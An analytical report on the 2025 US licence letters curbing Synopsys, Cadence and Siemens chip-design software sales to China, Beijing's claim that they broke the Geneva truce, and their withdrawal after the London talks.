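# China's Commerce Ministry and the 2025 US Curbs on Chip-Design Software

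## How the United States restricted chip-design software in May 2025

In late May 2025 the US Department of Commerce told the three leading suppliers of chip-design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, that they now needed a government licence to supply it to China. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, sent the instruction in private letters instead of publishing a rule. The first letter was dated 23 May, eleven days after the United States and China had issued a joint statement in Geneva suspending most of that spring's new tariffs for 90 days. China's Ministry of Commerce called the letters a breach of that truce. BIS withdrew them on 2 July, after talks in London that also dealt with China's limits on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics.

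Chip-design software is generally called electronic design automation, or EDA. Engineers use it to design, simulate and check a chip before a factory makes it. A large processor contains billions of transistors, too many to place and wire by hand, so a company cannot in practice design a modern chip without EDA tools.

### What the software does

Engineers start designing a chip by writing, in a specialised programming language, how data should move between the chip's storage cells on each tick of its clock and which logical operations should act on the data. This description is the register transfer level, or RTL. EDA software simulates it so that the engineers can find mistakes while they are still easy to fix. Other EDA programs then convert the description into a network of logic gates, give each gate a position on the silicon and route the wires between them, while limiting power use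 and making sure that signals arrive on time. The result is a layout file, commonly in a format called GDSII, with the exact geometry of every layer. The factory, or foundry, uses that file to make photomasks, the stencils through which it prints the pattern onto silicon. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022), which set out an earlier EDA control, describes this path from RTL to GDSII and notes that the military and aerospace industries design complex chips with the same class of software.

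Chip designers need updates and support after they buy EDA tools. Each foundry issues process design kits, which specify its transistors, and the tools have to work with the kit from the foundry that will make the chip. When a foundry revises its process, designers may need a new version of the tool as well as a new kit. A team that finds a fault late in a project also relies on the tool supplier's engineers to help resolve it.

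Customers unlock chip-design software with a licence key, which they have to renew when its term runs out. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) put keys and renewals in the same export-control category as the software they unlock, and gave chip-design tools as an example. BIS presented this as a clarification, but WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions on Semiconductors and Advanced Computing* (2024) counted it as a notable change, because each new key now amounted to a new export of the program. Any later export-licence requirement on chip-design tools would therefore cover renewals too.

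Synopsys and Cadence are American companies. Siemens is German, but its EDA business is the former Mentor Graphics, a US firm it bought in 2017, and BIS wrote to the group's American software subsidiary. Together the three held more than 70 per cent of China's EDA market in 2025, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as cited in a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025). An AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025) puts their share at 80 to 90 per cent of a market worth about $3.75 billion. The suppliers depended on China much less than it depended on them. China accounted for 16 per cent of Synopsys's revenue and about 12 per cent of Cadence's, according to *US government tells vendors to stop selling EDA in China*, an industry analyst's note from Schnitger Corp.

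### The letters of 23 and 29 May

Cadence and Siemens both date their letters to 23 May. Cadence disclosed its letter the following week in a filing with the US securities regulator. The head of Siemens's industrial software business confirmed the date on 4 June in *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (Hemmelgarn, 2025), which described new controls covering customers in China and Chinese military end users worldwide.

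Synopsys received its letter later, on 29 May. The day before, when it presented its quarterly results, an investor asked about reports of a letter, and management said the company had not received one, according to Schnitger Corp. In its announcement, Synopsys (2025) described the contents only as "new export restrictions related to China", so Cadence's account of the terms is the fullest.

Export Compliance Daily's *Multiple Companies Disclose Receiving BIS Orders to Halt China Exports* (2025) describes the terms in Cadence's filing. The company now needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer EDA software and technology in two categories of the US control list, 3D991 and 3E991, whenever a party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese "military end user" anywhere in the world. Because the first condition depended on location rather than nationality, Synopsys told its staff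 that the measures covered employees of global customers who worked at sites in China. A Western chip company with a design office there therefore lost access for that office.

The letters were broad because of the categories they used. 3D991 covers software for developing, producing or using a range of ordinary electronic components and equipment, and 3E991 covers the related technology, or technical know-how, according to the list headings reprinted by the marine insurer Standard Club. The reference page *Classification Details* lists anti-terrorism as the only reason for controlling 3D991. Controls for that reason alone do not normally require a licence for China, so before the letters a supplier could sell such a tool to an ordinary Chinese chip company without asking the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In an order about earlier sales by Cadence, BIS used these categories, among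 others, for both EDA software and design IP, the ready-made circuit blocks that chip designers license instead of designing their own. The letters could therefore cover some design IP as well as the tools.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Cadence that it had imposed the restriction because of an "unacceptable risk" that the software would go to military users or serve military purposes in China, according to Export Compliance Daily's report on the company's filing. There was precedent for this with EDA software. Between about September 2015 and September 2020, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary sold or lent controlled items 56 times to the Central South CAD Center, according to a BIS order. The centre was an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university on the Entity List, the US export blacklist. In July 2025 BIS fined Cadence $95 million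 for illegal exports, and the company admitted that employees of the subsidiary had knowingly transferred technology to developers of supercomputers for China's military modernisation and nuclear weapons programmes.

The Cadence case is evidence about one disguised buyer, but the letters covered every buyer in China. BIS also sent a letter on 23 May to Enterprise Products Partners, a pipeline company, requiring licences to export ethane and butane to China. According to Export Compliance Daily, that letter used nearly the same words about military diversion. Ethane is a raw material for plastics. Since BIS gave the same reason for restricting ethane and chip-design tools, it is hard to read that reason as a finding about EDA.

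According to Capital Brief's *US orders chip design software companies to stop Chinese sales*, the Commerce Department declined to discuss the letters with the Financial Times, but told the paper that it was "reviewing exports of strategic significance to China" and had in some cases suspended existing export licences. The EDA letters were part of this wider campaign, which also covered aviation parts, chemicals and machinery. Some observers suspected from the start that Washington wanted bargaining leverage, probably over rare earths.

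### How an "is informed" letter works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. For military risks, this power comes from BIS's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, a section of the US export regulations.

Under paragraph (a) of that section, a company needs a licence to send certain listed items to China if it knows, at the time of export, that they are going to a military end use or a military end user. "Military end use" includes building an item into a weapon and anything that supports the development, production or maintenance of one. "Military end user" covers the armed forces, the national police, most government intelligence bodies, and any person or entity whose activities are meant to support military end uses.

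Under paragraph (b), BIS itself may decide that "specific exports" of any item, listed or not, need a licence because the risk of military use or diversion is unacceptable, and notify the company. The exporter need not know of any military customer. The notice must come from the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration or at that official's direction. BIS may give it orally if a written version follows within two working days. BIS may also give notice in the Federal Register, the official gazette, but it does not have to, and it does not seem to have done so for EDA. Schnitger Corp's *Siemens' update on US China EDA ban* (2025) reports that a search of the bureau's notices, press releases and licensing pages in early June found no trace of the letters. Outsiders had to work out the terms from what the recipients chose to disclose.

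BIS had mostly used such letters against named customers. In November 2021 it sent Cadence one under the same paragraph (b) that covered only the Central South CAD Center, according to a Department of Justice court document. In an earlier letter, BIS told US companies that they needed licences to send certain technology to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, according to a Washington Post report in the Press Herald.

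Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* described the May letters as a novel use of the tool. BIS had moved from naming particular entities to treating China itself as the diversion risk. The regulation allows this only if "specific exports" can include sales to every customer in a country. That reading stretches the phrase, although the letters did specify the items and the destination. The EDA letters were not the first to go this far. The article cites an April 2025 letter in which BIS stopped Nvidia from exporting its H20 chips to China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

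Suppliers could still apply for a licence, so the requirement was not formally a ban, but their chances of approval in May 2025 were poor. Under the regulation, BIS starts from a presumption of denial where a military end use or user in China is involved, and applications for civilian customers were barely moving. BIS had begun pausing new licence applications about three months earlier, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Halting Many China-Related Exports, With More to Come, Sources Say* (2025). A senior BIS official said on 29 May that licensing officers had received no order to change their procedures for China, but many of those applications were still on hold.

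### The narrower controls that came before

Washington had restricted EDA exports before, on a much smaller scale. In August 2022, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule created a new category, 3D006, for software "specially designed" to develop chips with gate-all-around transistors. In these transistors, the gate, which switches the current on and off, completely surrounds the channel that the current flows through. BIS regarded the design as key to making chips at 3 nanometres and below, the most advanced generation at the time.

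Even for those chips, the control covered only software specially designed either for the path from RTL to GDSII or for optimising power or timing. The control came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate their export controls. BIS published the text, took comments for 30 days and delayed the start by 60 days. It also acknowledged that EDA suppliers sell general tools in modules, so it can be hard to tell which ones are specially designed for one type of transistor.

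The December 2024 rule added two more narrow categories, software for packaging several chips into one advanced device and software for multipatterning, which prints a single layer in several passes to get finer detail. It also restricted design software when the seller knows the customer will use it to design advanced chips for production in China, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Seeks to Further Strengthen Export Controls Targeting China's Advanced Semiconductor Industry*.

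All of these rules depended on what the software could do or what the customer meant to make with it. A Chinese company designing a simple washing-machine controller could therefore keep buying American tools until the May 2025 letters required a BIS licence for those sales.

### What stopped and what kept running

Kirkland & Ellis, a law firm, advised that the restrictions did not affect software already installed on a customer's own computers in China, but that suppliers could no longer provide updates, patches or other services. A design team could therefore keep using the version it had, but would face more problems over time as faults went unrepaired, foundries revised their design kits and licence keys came up for renewal.

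A source at a Chinese chip-design company told Caixin that by 29 May customers could not download Cadence's software or Siemens's Calibre, a tool for checking a finished layout against the foundry's rules. Synopsys's software was still accessible that day, which fits the later date of its letter. Siemens restricted access to everything it classified under 3D991 and 3E991.

Synopsys told its staff in an internal letter of 30 May that, on its "initial interpretation", the new restrictions broadly prohibited sales of its products and services in China from 29 May. Reuters saw the letter, and the Taipei Times reported it. Synopsys blocked sales and deliveries in China, stopped taking new orders until it had further clarification, and shut Chinese customers out of SolvNetPlus, its online support portal. It also withdrew its financial forecasts for the third quarter and for all of fiscal 2025,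 one day after issuing them. Cadence called the new requirements complex and asked BIS to explain them, but left its forecast in place.

The letters applied only to the companies that received them. Other EDA suppliers, including Chinese ones, could keep selling, and Schnitger Corp expected them to gain customers and software piracy to rise. Synopsys resumed some services in China in June, before the letters were withdrawn, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Siemens says US has lifted chip software curbs on China* (2025).

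## What the ministry said, and whether the Geneva deal supports it

China's Ministry of Commerce was already accusing Washington of breaking the Geneva truce before BIS sent its first letter about chip-design software. That complaint concerned artificial intelligence chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. The ministry added the software curbs to its complaint on 2 June, ten days after the letters to Cadence and Siemens. By then US officials were accusing China of breaking the truce by holding back rare earths.

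### From Huawei chips to EDA

On 13 May, the day after the two governments published the Geneva joint statement, BIS announced that using certain Huawei Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" would violate US export controls. Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025) reports that BIS later removed those words from its press release. The ministry first attacked the notice at its 15 May press conference. The ministry's official transcript, *MOFCOM Regular Press Conference (May 15, 2025)* (2025), shows that the spokesperson called the notice "unilateral coercion" but did not describe it as a breach of the Geneva deal.

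The ministry made that charge on 19 May. It said that the new wording had not changed the substance of the guidance, and that China had told Washington the guidance seriously violated the consensus reached in Geneva, according to *China urges U.S. to correct discriminatory chip export guidance* (2025), a report by the state broadcaster CGTN. The ministry usually calls the outcome of the talks a "consensus", and it uses the word to cover more than the published text contains. CGTN dates the original notice to 7 May, but the accusation would make no sense if the notice came before the deal. The later date is more likely, because Ni (2025) also reports, in *无端指责中方违反共识,陆续出台多项打压措施,商务部批美方不断挑起新摩擦* for the Chinese-language Global Times, that BIS issued the notice the day after the joint statement.

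Two days later the ministry warned that anyone who carried out the US chip measures, or helped to, might be violating China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* explains that the law lets an injured Chinese company sue for damages and lets officials summon offenders and order them to change course. Chinese authorities had rarely enforced the provision, but this was the most concrete threat the ministry made in these weeks, and it concerned Huawei's chips. The published accounts of the ministry's June statements contain no similar warning about EDA. Such a warning would have left Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens unable to obey both governments.

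Newspapers had been reporting the EDA cut-off for a day when the ministry held its next press conference on 29 May. Asked what talks had taken place since Geneva, the spokesperson said China had complained to Washington about its "abuse of export control measures in the semiconductor sector" and other practices, according to the ministry's *MOFCOM Regular Press Conference (May 29, 2025)* (2025). The spokesperson did not mention design software, and neither did the Chinese embassy in Washington, which used almost the same words the next day.

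On 2 June the ministry listed three American measures that it said had undermined the Geneva consensus: the AI chip guidance, the halting of EDA sales to China, and the announcement that Washington would revoke Chinese students' visas. This was apparently the first time the ministry named EDA, which does not appear in the reported statements of 15, 19, 21 or 29 May. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian repeated the list on 3 June, using the phrase "blocking EDA sales" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on June 3, 2025*, 2025). The commerce ministry repeated the accusation in general terms at a press conference on 5 June. A brief summary of the 5 June event on the news site Coinlive does not mention EDA.

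### The argument of 2 June

The ministry was replying to US officials who had accused China of violating the deal. The fullest English versions of the reply are Global Times' *US seriously undermines consensus reached during talks in Geneva* (2025) and Xinhua's *U.S. seriously undermines consensus reached during talks in Geneva* (2025). The argument runs as follows:

1. After 12 May China did what it had agreed to do. It cancelled or suspended the relevant tariffs and other measures it had adopted against the US "reciprocal tariffs", the duties that President Trump announced on 2 April.
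2. The United States then introduced several new restrictions that discriminated against China, including the one on EDA.
3. These restrictions violated what Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed by telephone on 17 January, and undermined the Geneva consensus.
4. The American accusation against China is therefore false.

The conclusion follows only from the claim about China's own conduct. Proof that the United States broke the deal would not show that China kept it, since both could have broken it.

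The ministry ended by threatening "forceful measures" to protect China's interests if Washington persisted. It did not say what they would be, and *China slams U.S. for 'exacerbating the uncertainty'* (Bodeen, 2025) called the retaliation "unspecified". In the Chinese wording that Ni quotes, China would "continue" to take such measures, but Xinhua's English version omits "continue". The ministry did not identify a measure already under way in either version.

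### What the United States promised in Geneva

The White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025) is short and mostly concerns tariffs. The United States committed, by 14 May, to suspend for 90 days 24 percentage points of the tariff it had announced on 2 April, keeping the remaining 10, and to remove the increases it had ordered on 8 and 9 April. China committed to matching tariff cuts and promised to "adopt all necessary administrative measures to suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures" it had taken against the United States since 2 April.

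The United States made no corresponding promise about non-tariff measures. The text does not mention US export controls, and neither government promised not to impose new restrictions during the 90 days. Xinhua's *Joint Statement on China-U.S. Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), on the Chinese government's website, contains the same commitments, so a difference between the two texts cannot explain the dispute.

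The EDA letters therefore did not breach the joint statement as written. On 30 May, an unnamed US official told Reuters that the deal covered tariffs and Chinese non-tariff countermeasures, but not US export controls (*Trump says China has 'totally violated' Geneva deal with US*). The official had an obvious interest in saying so, but the text supports the claim.

It seems unlikely that the American negotiators privately promised to freeze export controls. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who led the Chinese side, told reporters in Geneva on 11 May that the joint statement would summarise the outcome of the talks. Neither he nor the two vice-ministers at the press conference mentioned export controls, according to the transcript on Geopolitechs. Such a promise would also have been a large departure from earlier US policy. The Biden administration had often presented export controls as something China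 could not bargain over, according to *London Calling*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. A concession of that size would normally appear in some form in the joint statement or in the Chinese delegation's account of its success.

The telephone call of 17 January, which took place before Trump's inauguration, gives the ministry even less support. In the published accounts of its 2 June statement, the ministry does not say which part of the leaders' agreement the EDA curbs had violated, and it has not pointed to any specific term about trade restrictions. On 15 May its spokesperson had described the Geneva talks as building on the "important consensus" from the call, which makes the call a source of general principles for the negotiations.

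The ministry's better argument is based on the purpose of the truce. In the preamble, the two governments promised to proceed in a spirit of "mutual opening, continued communication, cooperation, and mutual respect". They also agreed to create a mechanism for further talks under He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. He Weiwen, a Chinese trade scholar whom Ni interviewed, argued that Washington had violated the principle of respect and consultation by imposing its measures unilaterally instead of using this mechanism.

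The ministry's argument has some merit, because the negotiators had just created a channel for raising concerns when, less than two weeks later, BIS began sending the EDA letters. But the joint statement provides only that the two sides "may" hold working-level consultations as required, and does not oblige either to consult before acting. The ministry also weakens its argument by including student visas in its list. A consensus broad enough to cover visas would cover almost any unfriendly act by either government, including several of China's.

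### What China suspended and what it kept

China carried out a good part of its side of the deal. It cut its tariffs from 14 May, and on the same day the ministry suspended measures it had announced on 4 and 9 April against two groups of US entities. Under those measures, Chinese companies could not send dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, to 28 entities on China's export control list. Another 17 entities, on the "unreliable entity list", could not trade with China or make new investments there. The ministry said it was acting to implement the Geneva talks, according to a translation on Geopolitechs.

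The relief was partial. The ministry suspended its measures against the 28 entities for 90 days, but Chinese exporters still had to apply for a licence to send them dual-use items. It also suspended its measures against the 17 entities, for 90 days in 11 cases and for no stated period in the other six, but companies in China still had to apply for permission to deal with any of the 17.

Rare-earth licensing stayed in place. The ministry had introduced it in *Announcement No.18 of 2025* on 4 April, two days after Trump announced the tariffs. From that day, exporters to any country needed a licence for seven elements: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The rule covered metals, alloys, oxides and other compounds, as well as magnets containing samarium, terbium or dysprosium.

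Whether China had promised in Geneva to lift this requirement depends on whether it was a "countermeasure" taken "against the United States". The timing suggests it was. The ministry announced it within the period the joint statement covers, and on the same day as some of the entity listings it later suspended to carry out the deal. In *China's sanctions gambit*, a study of Chinese economic coercion, Bohman, Wong and Ferguson (2025) treat the licensing as part of China's retaliation for the tariffs.

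The official wording, however, suggests that the controls were not a countermeasure to US tariffs. In the announcement, the ministry cited national security and non-proliferation as reasons for the controls and did not mention tariffs. In an answer the same day, translated in Bloominglobal's *China Implements Export Controls on Certain Medium and Heavy Rare Earth Materials* (2025), it called such controls a "common international practice". The controls also apply to Germany and Japan, which makes them harder to describe as a measure against the United States. McLarty Associates (2025), a consultancy, pointed out in May that Chinese agencies had not publicly described most of their non-tariff measures as countermeasures, which left the agencies some discretion over what to lift. The negotiators could have prevented the dispute by listing the measures they meant.

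On 15 May Reuters asked the ministry whether it would soon suspend the rare-earth controls, and the spokesperson replied, "I don't have anything to offer at this moment." On 29 May CNBC asked under what conditions China would cancel or suspend them. The spokesperson again called controls on dual-use items an international practice, referred the reporter to China's export control law, and named no conditions. The spokesperson did not say on either occasion that the Geneva deal left rare earths out, which would have been the natural reply if the ministry thought the point was clear. But spokespeople avoid questions for many reasons, so this is weak evidence.

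On balance, China's licensing rule looks like a countermeasure, because the ministry announced it during a tariff fight, alongside other measures that it later acknowledged were linked to that fight. But this is not certain. The rule applies worldwide and is based on security, so China can defensibly read the Geneva deal's imprecise clause on countermeasures as not covering it.

In its own summary on 2 June, the ministry implicitly relied on that reading. It said China had cancelled or suspended "relevant" measures aimed at the "reciprocal tariffs", whereas the joint statement covers non-tariff countermeasures against the United States in general. The narrower description leaves out anything that China had officially justified on other grounds. Besides rare-earth licensing, this could include other steps that Bohman and colleagues list from the same weeks in April, such as a halt to poultry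 and sorghum imports, for which China cited food safety, and an anti-monopoly investigation into the chemical company DuPont.

### The American accusation

On 30 May Trump wrote on social media that China had "TOTALLY VIOLATED ITS AGREEMENT WITH US". He did not say how, but US officials did. Greer told CNBC that China was "slow rolling their compliance" and continued to "choke off" critical minerals and magnets (Ma, *U.S. trade rep says China still restricts rare earths*, 2025). Bessent said on 1 June that China was withholding products it had "agreed to release", and confirmed that he meant rare earths. He was less sure of the motive than Trump, saying, "Maybe it's a glitch in the Chinese system, maybe it's intentional" (CBS News transcript, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"*, 2025).

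The officials had good reason to complain about delays. Bohman and colleagues found that Chinese exporters had been filing large numbers of applications since late April, and that the ministry had approved only a small fraction by early June. The shortage slowed deliveries to carmakers, chip manufacturers, aerospace firms and defence contractors around the world, and some European companies reportedly had to stop production.

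The promise that the delays broke is harder to identify. If rare-earth licensing was a countermeasure under the joint statement, China had to take the steps needed to suspend or remove it by 14 May, and approving licences faster would not have been enough. If it was not a countermeasure, the statement imposed no obligation concerning it. The US official who spoke to Reuters complained that China was moving slowly on "promises to issue export licenses", but the joint statement contains no such promise. China may have given one orally. The Wall Street Journal, in a report relayed by Seed Daily, cited sources who said that a demand for China to resume rare-earth exports was key to the deal. So the American charge, as officials explained it, also relied on something outside the published text.

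China had cut its tariffs and suspended the entity measures, so the accusation that it had "totally violated" the deal was wrong. It would have been fair to say that China had not carried out the part of the deal that mattered most to Washington.

The rare-earth dispute may also explain why BIS sent the EDA letters. CSIS describes the American controls on design tools, jet engines and ethane as a response to China's continued rare-earth controls, and Ma cites similar reports. If so, the letters were retaliation for a suspected breach, whereas BIS had told Cadence that it was acting because of a risk of military use.

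### Whether a licence requirement "halts sales"

The ministry's phrase "halting sales of chip design software" was legally imprecise, because the letters did not formally ban sales. It was roughly right about their effect, because with so many licence applications on hold, the letters came close to a ban for the three companies that received them.

The same test applies to China's rare-earth controls, which also left trade formally open while officials approved few applications. If stalled approvals turned the EDA requirement into a halt on sales, Greer could fairly say that China was choking off magnets. By 2 June, China's licensing had been in force for about two months, but the first EDA letters had been in force for only ten days, too short a time to see how BIS would treat applications under them.

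On 14 May the ministry ended its outright ban on dual-use exports to the 28 US entities but still required licences for those exports, and it presented the change as carrying out the Geneva deal. That makes sense only if a licence requirement is much milder than a ban, a distinction that the ministry's later phrase about EDA ignored.

### The text and the spirit of the deal

The literal wording of the joint statement favours Washington. The United States had made no promise about export controls, so the EDA letters did not break any commitment. China had promised to lift its non-tariff countermeasures, and rare-earth licensing was probably one of them.

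By a broader standard, both governments fell short, because each put pressure on the other's industries during the truce. The ministry has the stronger complaint about timing. China kept a restriction it had imposed before Geneva, while the United States added a new one afterwards, a week before Trump made any public accusation against China. China's licensing, however, did wider damage, harming countries that had no part in the dispute.

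Each government used the standard that suited it. US officials held their own side to the published text but held China to promises about licences that the text does not contain. The ministry said the EDA letters violated the spirit of Geneva, but defended rare-earth licensing as a separate matter of export-control law. Its argument of 2 June fails because, if the deal was broad enough to forbid the EDA letters, China had not kept it either, since it was still holding up rare-earth exports.

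## How the curbs were lifted after the London talks

President Trump and President Xi Jinping spoke by phone on 5 June 2025, while each government was accusing the other of breaking the Geneva truce. Their negotiators met in London on 9 and 10 June and agreed in principle on how to carry out the Geneva deal. BIS withdrew its letters on EDA on 2 July.

### From the leaders' call to the London framework

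In their June call, the leaders were trying to calm disputes that threatened to derail the trade talks, according to AP's *The US and China have agreed on a framework* (2025). The ministry later described the negotiators' task as carrying out the "important consensus" from the call, without setting out its terms. It had based part of its 2 June complaint on the leaders' January call, but its later statements cited the June call.

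The London talks were the first meeting of the consultation mechanism the two governments had created in Geneva. The resulting London framework dealt with export restrictions on both sides. According to Reuters' *China navigates delicate US truce while affirming trade consensus*, China would speed up rare-earth shipments to the United States, and Washington would lift the curbs it had imposed in the weeks before the talks. Kurtenbach and Weissert (2025) report in *Bessent says new U.S.-China deal is a sign of 'de-escalation'* that the United States also agreed to stop trying to revoke Chinese students' visas. The package therefore covered two of the three American measures the ministry had condemned on 2 June. Neither account mentions the third, the guidance on Huawei's chips.

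The two governments do not appear to have published the text of the framework. Its terms are known only from officials' accounts, which differ between the two sides.

### Why the software curbs outlasted the talks

The delay was partly procedural, because the negotiators had agreed only in principle and Trump and Xi still had to approve the result. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, said that the two sides had signed the deal two days earlier. Approval and the remaining details had therefore taken about two weeks.

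Signing the truce did not end the curbs either, because Washington wanted China to deliver rare earths first. "They're going to deliver rare earths to us," Lutnick said, and once they did, "we'll take down our countermeasures". *Lutnick says U.S.-China trade truce signed, 10 deals imminent* (Dlouhy, Leinz and Mathieu, 2025) lists curbs on ethane, chip software and jet engines among these countermeasures, and reports that American companies were still waiting for China to approve shipments.

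US officials had reason to be cautious. China's exports of rare-earth magnets to the United States fell from 967 tons in January to 272 tons in April and 51 tons in May, according to NTD's *US Lifts China Export Curbs on Chip Design Software, Ethane* (2025). On 12 June, two days after the London talks, a ministry spokesperson said only that China would consider reasonable civilian demand and keep approving applications that met its rules, according to MNI's *China, U.S. To Maintain Dialogue*. Two weeks later the ministry said it was speeding up its reviews and had approved an unspecified number of applications.

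Some in Beijing thought Washington was the one delaying. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry's research institute, told Global Times on 27 June that the United States did not yet seem to have acted on the consensus, while China was carrying out its commitments.

Washington lifted the curbs before rare-earth exports had fully recovered. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 1 July that exports to the United States were still below their pre-April level, but that he was confident China would keep its side of the deal. BIS withdrew the EDA letters the next day. This fits Lutnick's condition if he meant that shipments had to start, not return to normal.

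### What the ministry confirmed on 27 June

The ministry first described the exchange publicly on 27 June, in a written answer to a reporter. The reporter had asked about American statements that China would speed up rare-earth exports and that the United States would lift restrictions in return. The ministry replied that the two sides had recently, "with approval", confirmed the details of the framework. In the translation by S&P Global's *China, US establish trade framework for 'controlled item' exports* (2025), it then described each side's part:

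- China, acting under its own law, "will review and approve" applications to export controlled items if they meet the conditions.
- The United States "will cancel a series of restrictive measures taken against China accordingly".

The United States had to end its restrictions, while China had to review licence applications under its own law, with its officials deciding which ones met the conditions. The ministry set no number of licences and no deadline. The reporter had asked about rare earths, but the ministry referred to "controlled items" and did not specifically mention exports to the United States.

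The Chinese verb, *shenpi*, makes the two sides' accounts differ further. It means to examine an application and decide whether to approve it, so translators can render it as "review" or as "review and approve". If the ministry had examined every application and rejected most of them, it could have said that it had kept its word, while Lutnick could have said that China had not delivered.

China also kept its licensing system, which Kurtenbach and Weissert point out let Beijing speed up or slow down approvals as it wished. US suppliers would no longer need permission for each sale once the United States withdrew its letters, though BIS could respond to China by issuing new ones quickly and without notice.

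In May the ministry's spokesperson had defended the rare-earth controls as an ordinary international practice. The word "accordingly" weakens that position, because with it the ministry presented the American concessions as made in return for its licensing decisions. The ministry did not concede that the licensing had been a countermeasure to US tariffs, but it accepted that the licences were part of the bargain.

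### The letters of 2 July

BIS lifted the restrictions the same way it had imposed them, by writing to each EDA supplier individually. Synopsys announced on 2 July that a BIS letter received that day had rescinded the restrictions of 29 May, "effective immediately". In a regulatory filing reproduced by The Fly, a financial news service, Cadence reported the same about the restrictions in its 23 May letter. Neither company gave a reason for the withdrawal, and the Commerce Department did not immediately answer questions from Reuters.

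Siemens told Caixin on 3 July that it had already reopened full access to its software and resumed sales and technical support in China. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that Synopsys expected to need up to three business days to update its systems, citing a staff letter seen by Reuters. Cadence said it was still restoring access.

The withdrawal cancelled only the requirements in the May letters, not the narrower EDA controls that BIS had imposed by published rule in 2022 and 2024. In *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025), Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, doubted that the Biden-era chip controls were now open to negotiation too.

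### Ethane, aircraft engines and nuclear equipment

Chip-design software was one of several American exports in the exchange. By 4 July companies had confirmed on the record that the curbs on the software and on ethane had been lifted, but the evidence that the curbs on aircraft engines had been lifted came from unnamed sources.

| Item | US measure | Position by 4 July 2025 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
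| EDA software | New licence requirement | Withdrawn on 2 July | Statements by Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens |
| Ethane | New licence requirement | Withdrawn on 2 July | Filings by Enterprise Products Partners and Energy Transfer |
| Aircraft engines and parts | Suspension of existing licences | Reportedly lifted on 3 July for GE Aerospace and at least one other company | Unnamed sources |
| Equipment for nuclear power plants | Suspension of existing licences | Unclear | No confirmation |

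The ethane letters show most clearly how Washington adjusted the pressure. BIS required a licence for ethane and butane on 23 May, then dropped butane and issued a new letter covering only ethane on 1 June. Two days later it told Enterprise that it intended to refuse emergency requests to ship three cargoes totalling 2.2 million barrels, according to Export Compliance Daily. Shipments to China averaged 257,000 barrels a day in May and stopped in June.

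On 25 June, about a day after the two sides signed the deal, BIS partly relaxed the ethane rule. Its letter, which Enterprise Products Partners published in a regulatory filing, allowed the company to load tankers and anchor them in foreign ports, but not to unload in China without further permission. Cargoes could therefore wait near their buyers while Washington waited for rare-earth shipments. At least eight vessels were heading for China when BIS removed the requirement on 2 July, according to *US paves way to resume ethane exports to China amid trade truce* (Somasekhar and Freifeld, 2025). None of the EDA suppliers reported a similar intermediate letter, although Synopsys had resumed some services in June.

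A day later, on 3 July, the United States cleared GE Aerospace to resume aircraft engine deliveries to COMAC, China's state-owned aircraft maker, and lifted another aerospace company's licence suspensions, unnamed sources told Reuters. The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, had similar information from an industry source. It said the ban had lasted roughly five weeks and had also covered components from Honeywell and RTX.

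### The ministry's answer of 4 July

On 4 July a reporter asked the ministry about notices from the US Commerce Department that allowed exports of EDA software, ethane and aircraft engines to resume. The ministry replied that the United States had lifted "a series of restrictive measures" and had informed China of the details. It did not specify the items, as CGTN's *China says U.S. notified it about lifting some restrictive measures* notes.

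Reuters nevertheless reported that the ministry had confirmed the resumption of all three exports. The inference is reasonable because the ministry was answering a question about them and did not dispute its premise. But the ministry did not specify the exports, so its answer does not establish which curbs Washington had lifted. This matters little for EDA, because the suppliers had already confirmed that the curbs on their software were withdrawn.

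The ministry was again vague about China's own part, saying that it was handling applications for "eligible" controlled items under its laws. Xinhua translated the ministry's verb as "reviewing", while Zhong (2025), in *China, US confirm details to implement leaders' consensus and ease trade restrictions*, a report for the state-run China Daily, used "reviewing and approving". Export Compliance Daily's *Beijing Says It's 'Approving' Export Applications to Match US Moves* (2025) used the stronger reading in its headline but noted that the spokesperson had given no specific details.

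The ministry also called the London framework "hard-won", said that dialogue and cooperation were the right path, and warned that "blackmail and coercion will lead nowhere", as translated in AFP's *China says US lifted some export curbs, warns against 'blackmail'* (2025). State media softened the phrase in English, to "threats and coercion" in Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry says dialogue, cooperation are right way* (2025) and "coercion and intimidation" in Global Times' *China, US step up efforts to implement London framework outcomes* (2025).

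The ministry then urged Washington to "further correct its erroneous practices". This wording implies that withdrawing the EDA letters corrected a wrong, which the United States would have owed China in any case. In the same answer, the ministry also called the withdrawal a "corresponding" step, which implies that it was part of a trade. The second description fits the events better. It also makes the warning about coercion hard to accept at face value, because each government had just used its own restrictions to get the other's eased.

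### Security or bargaining?

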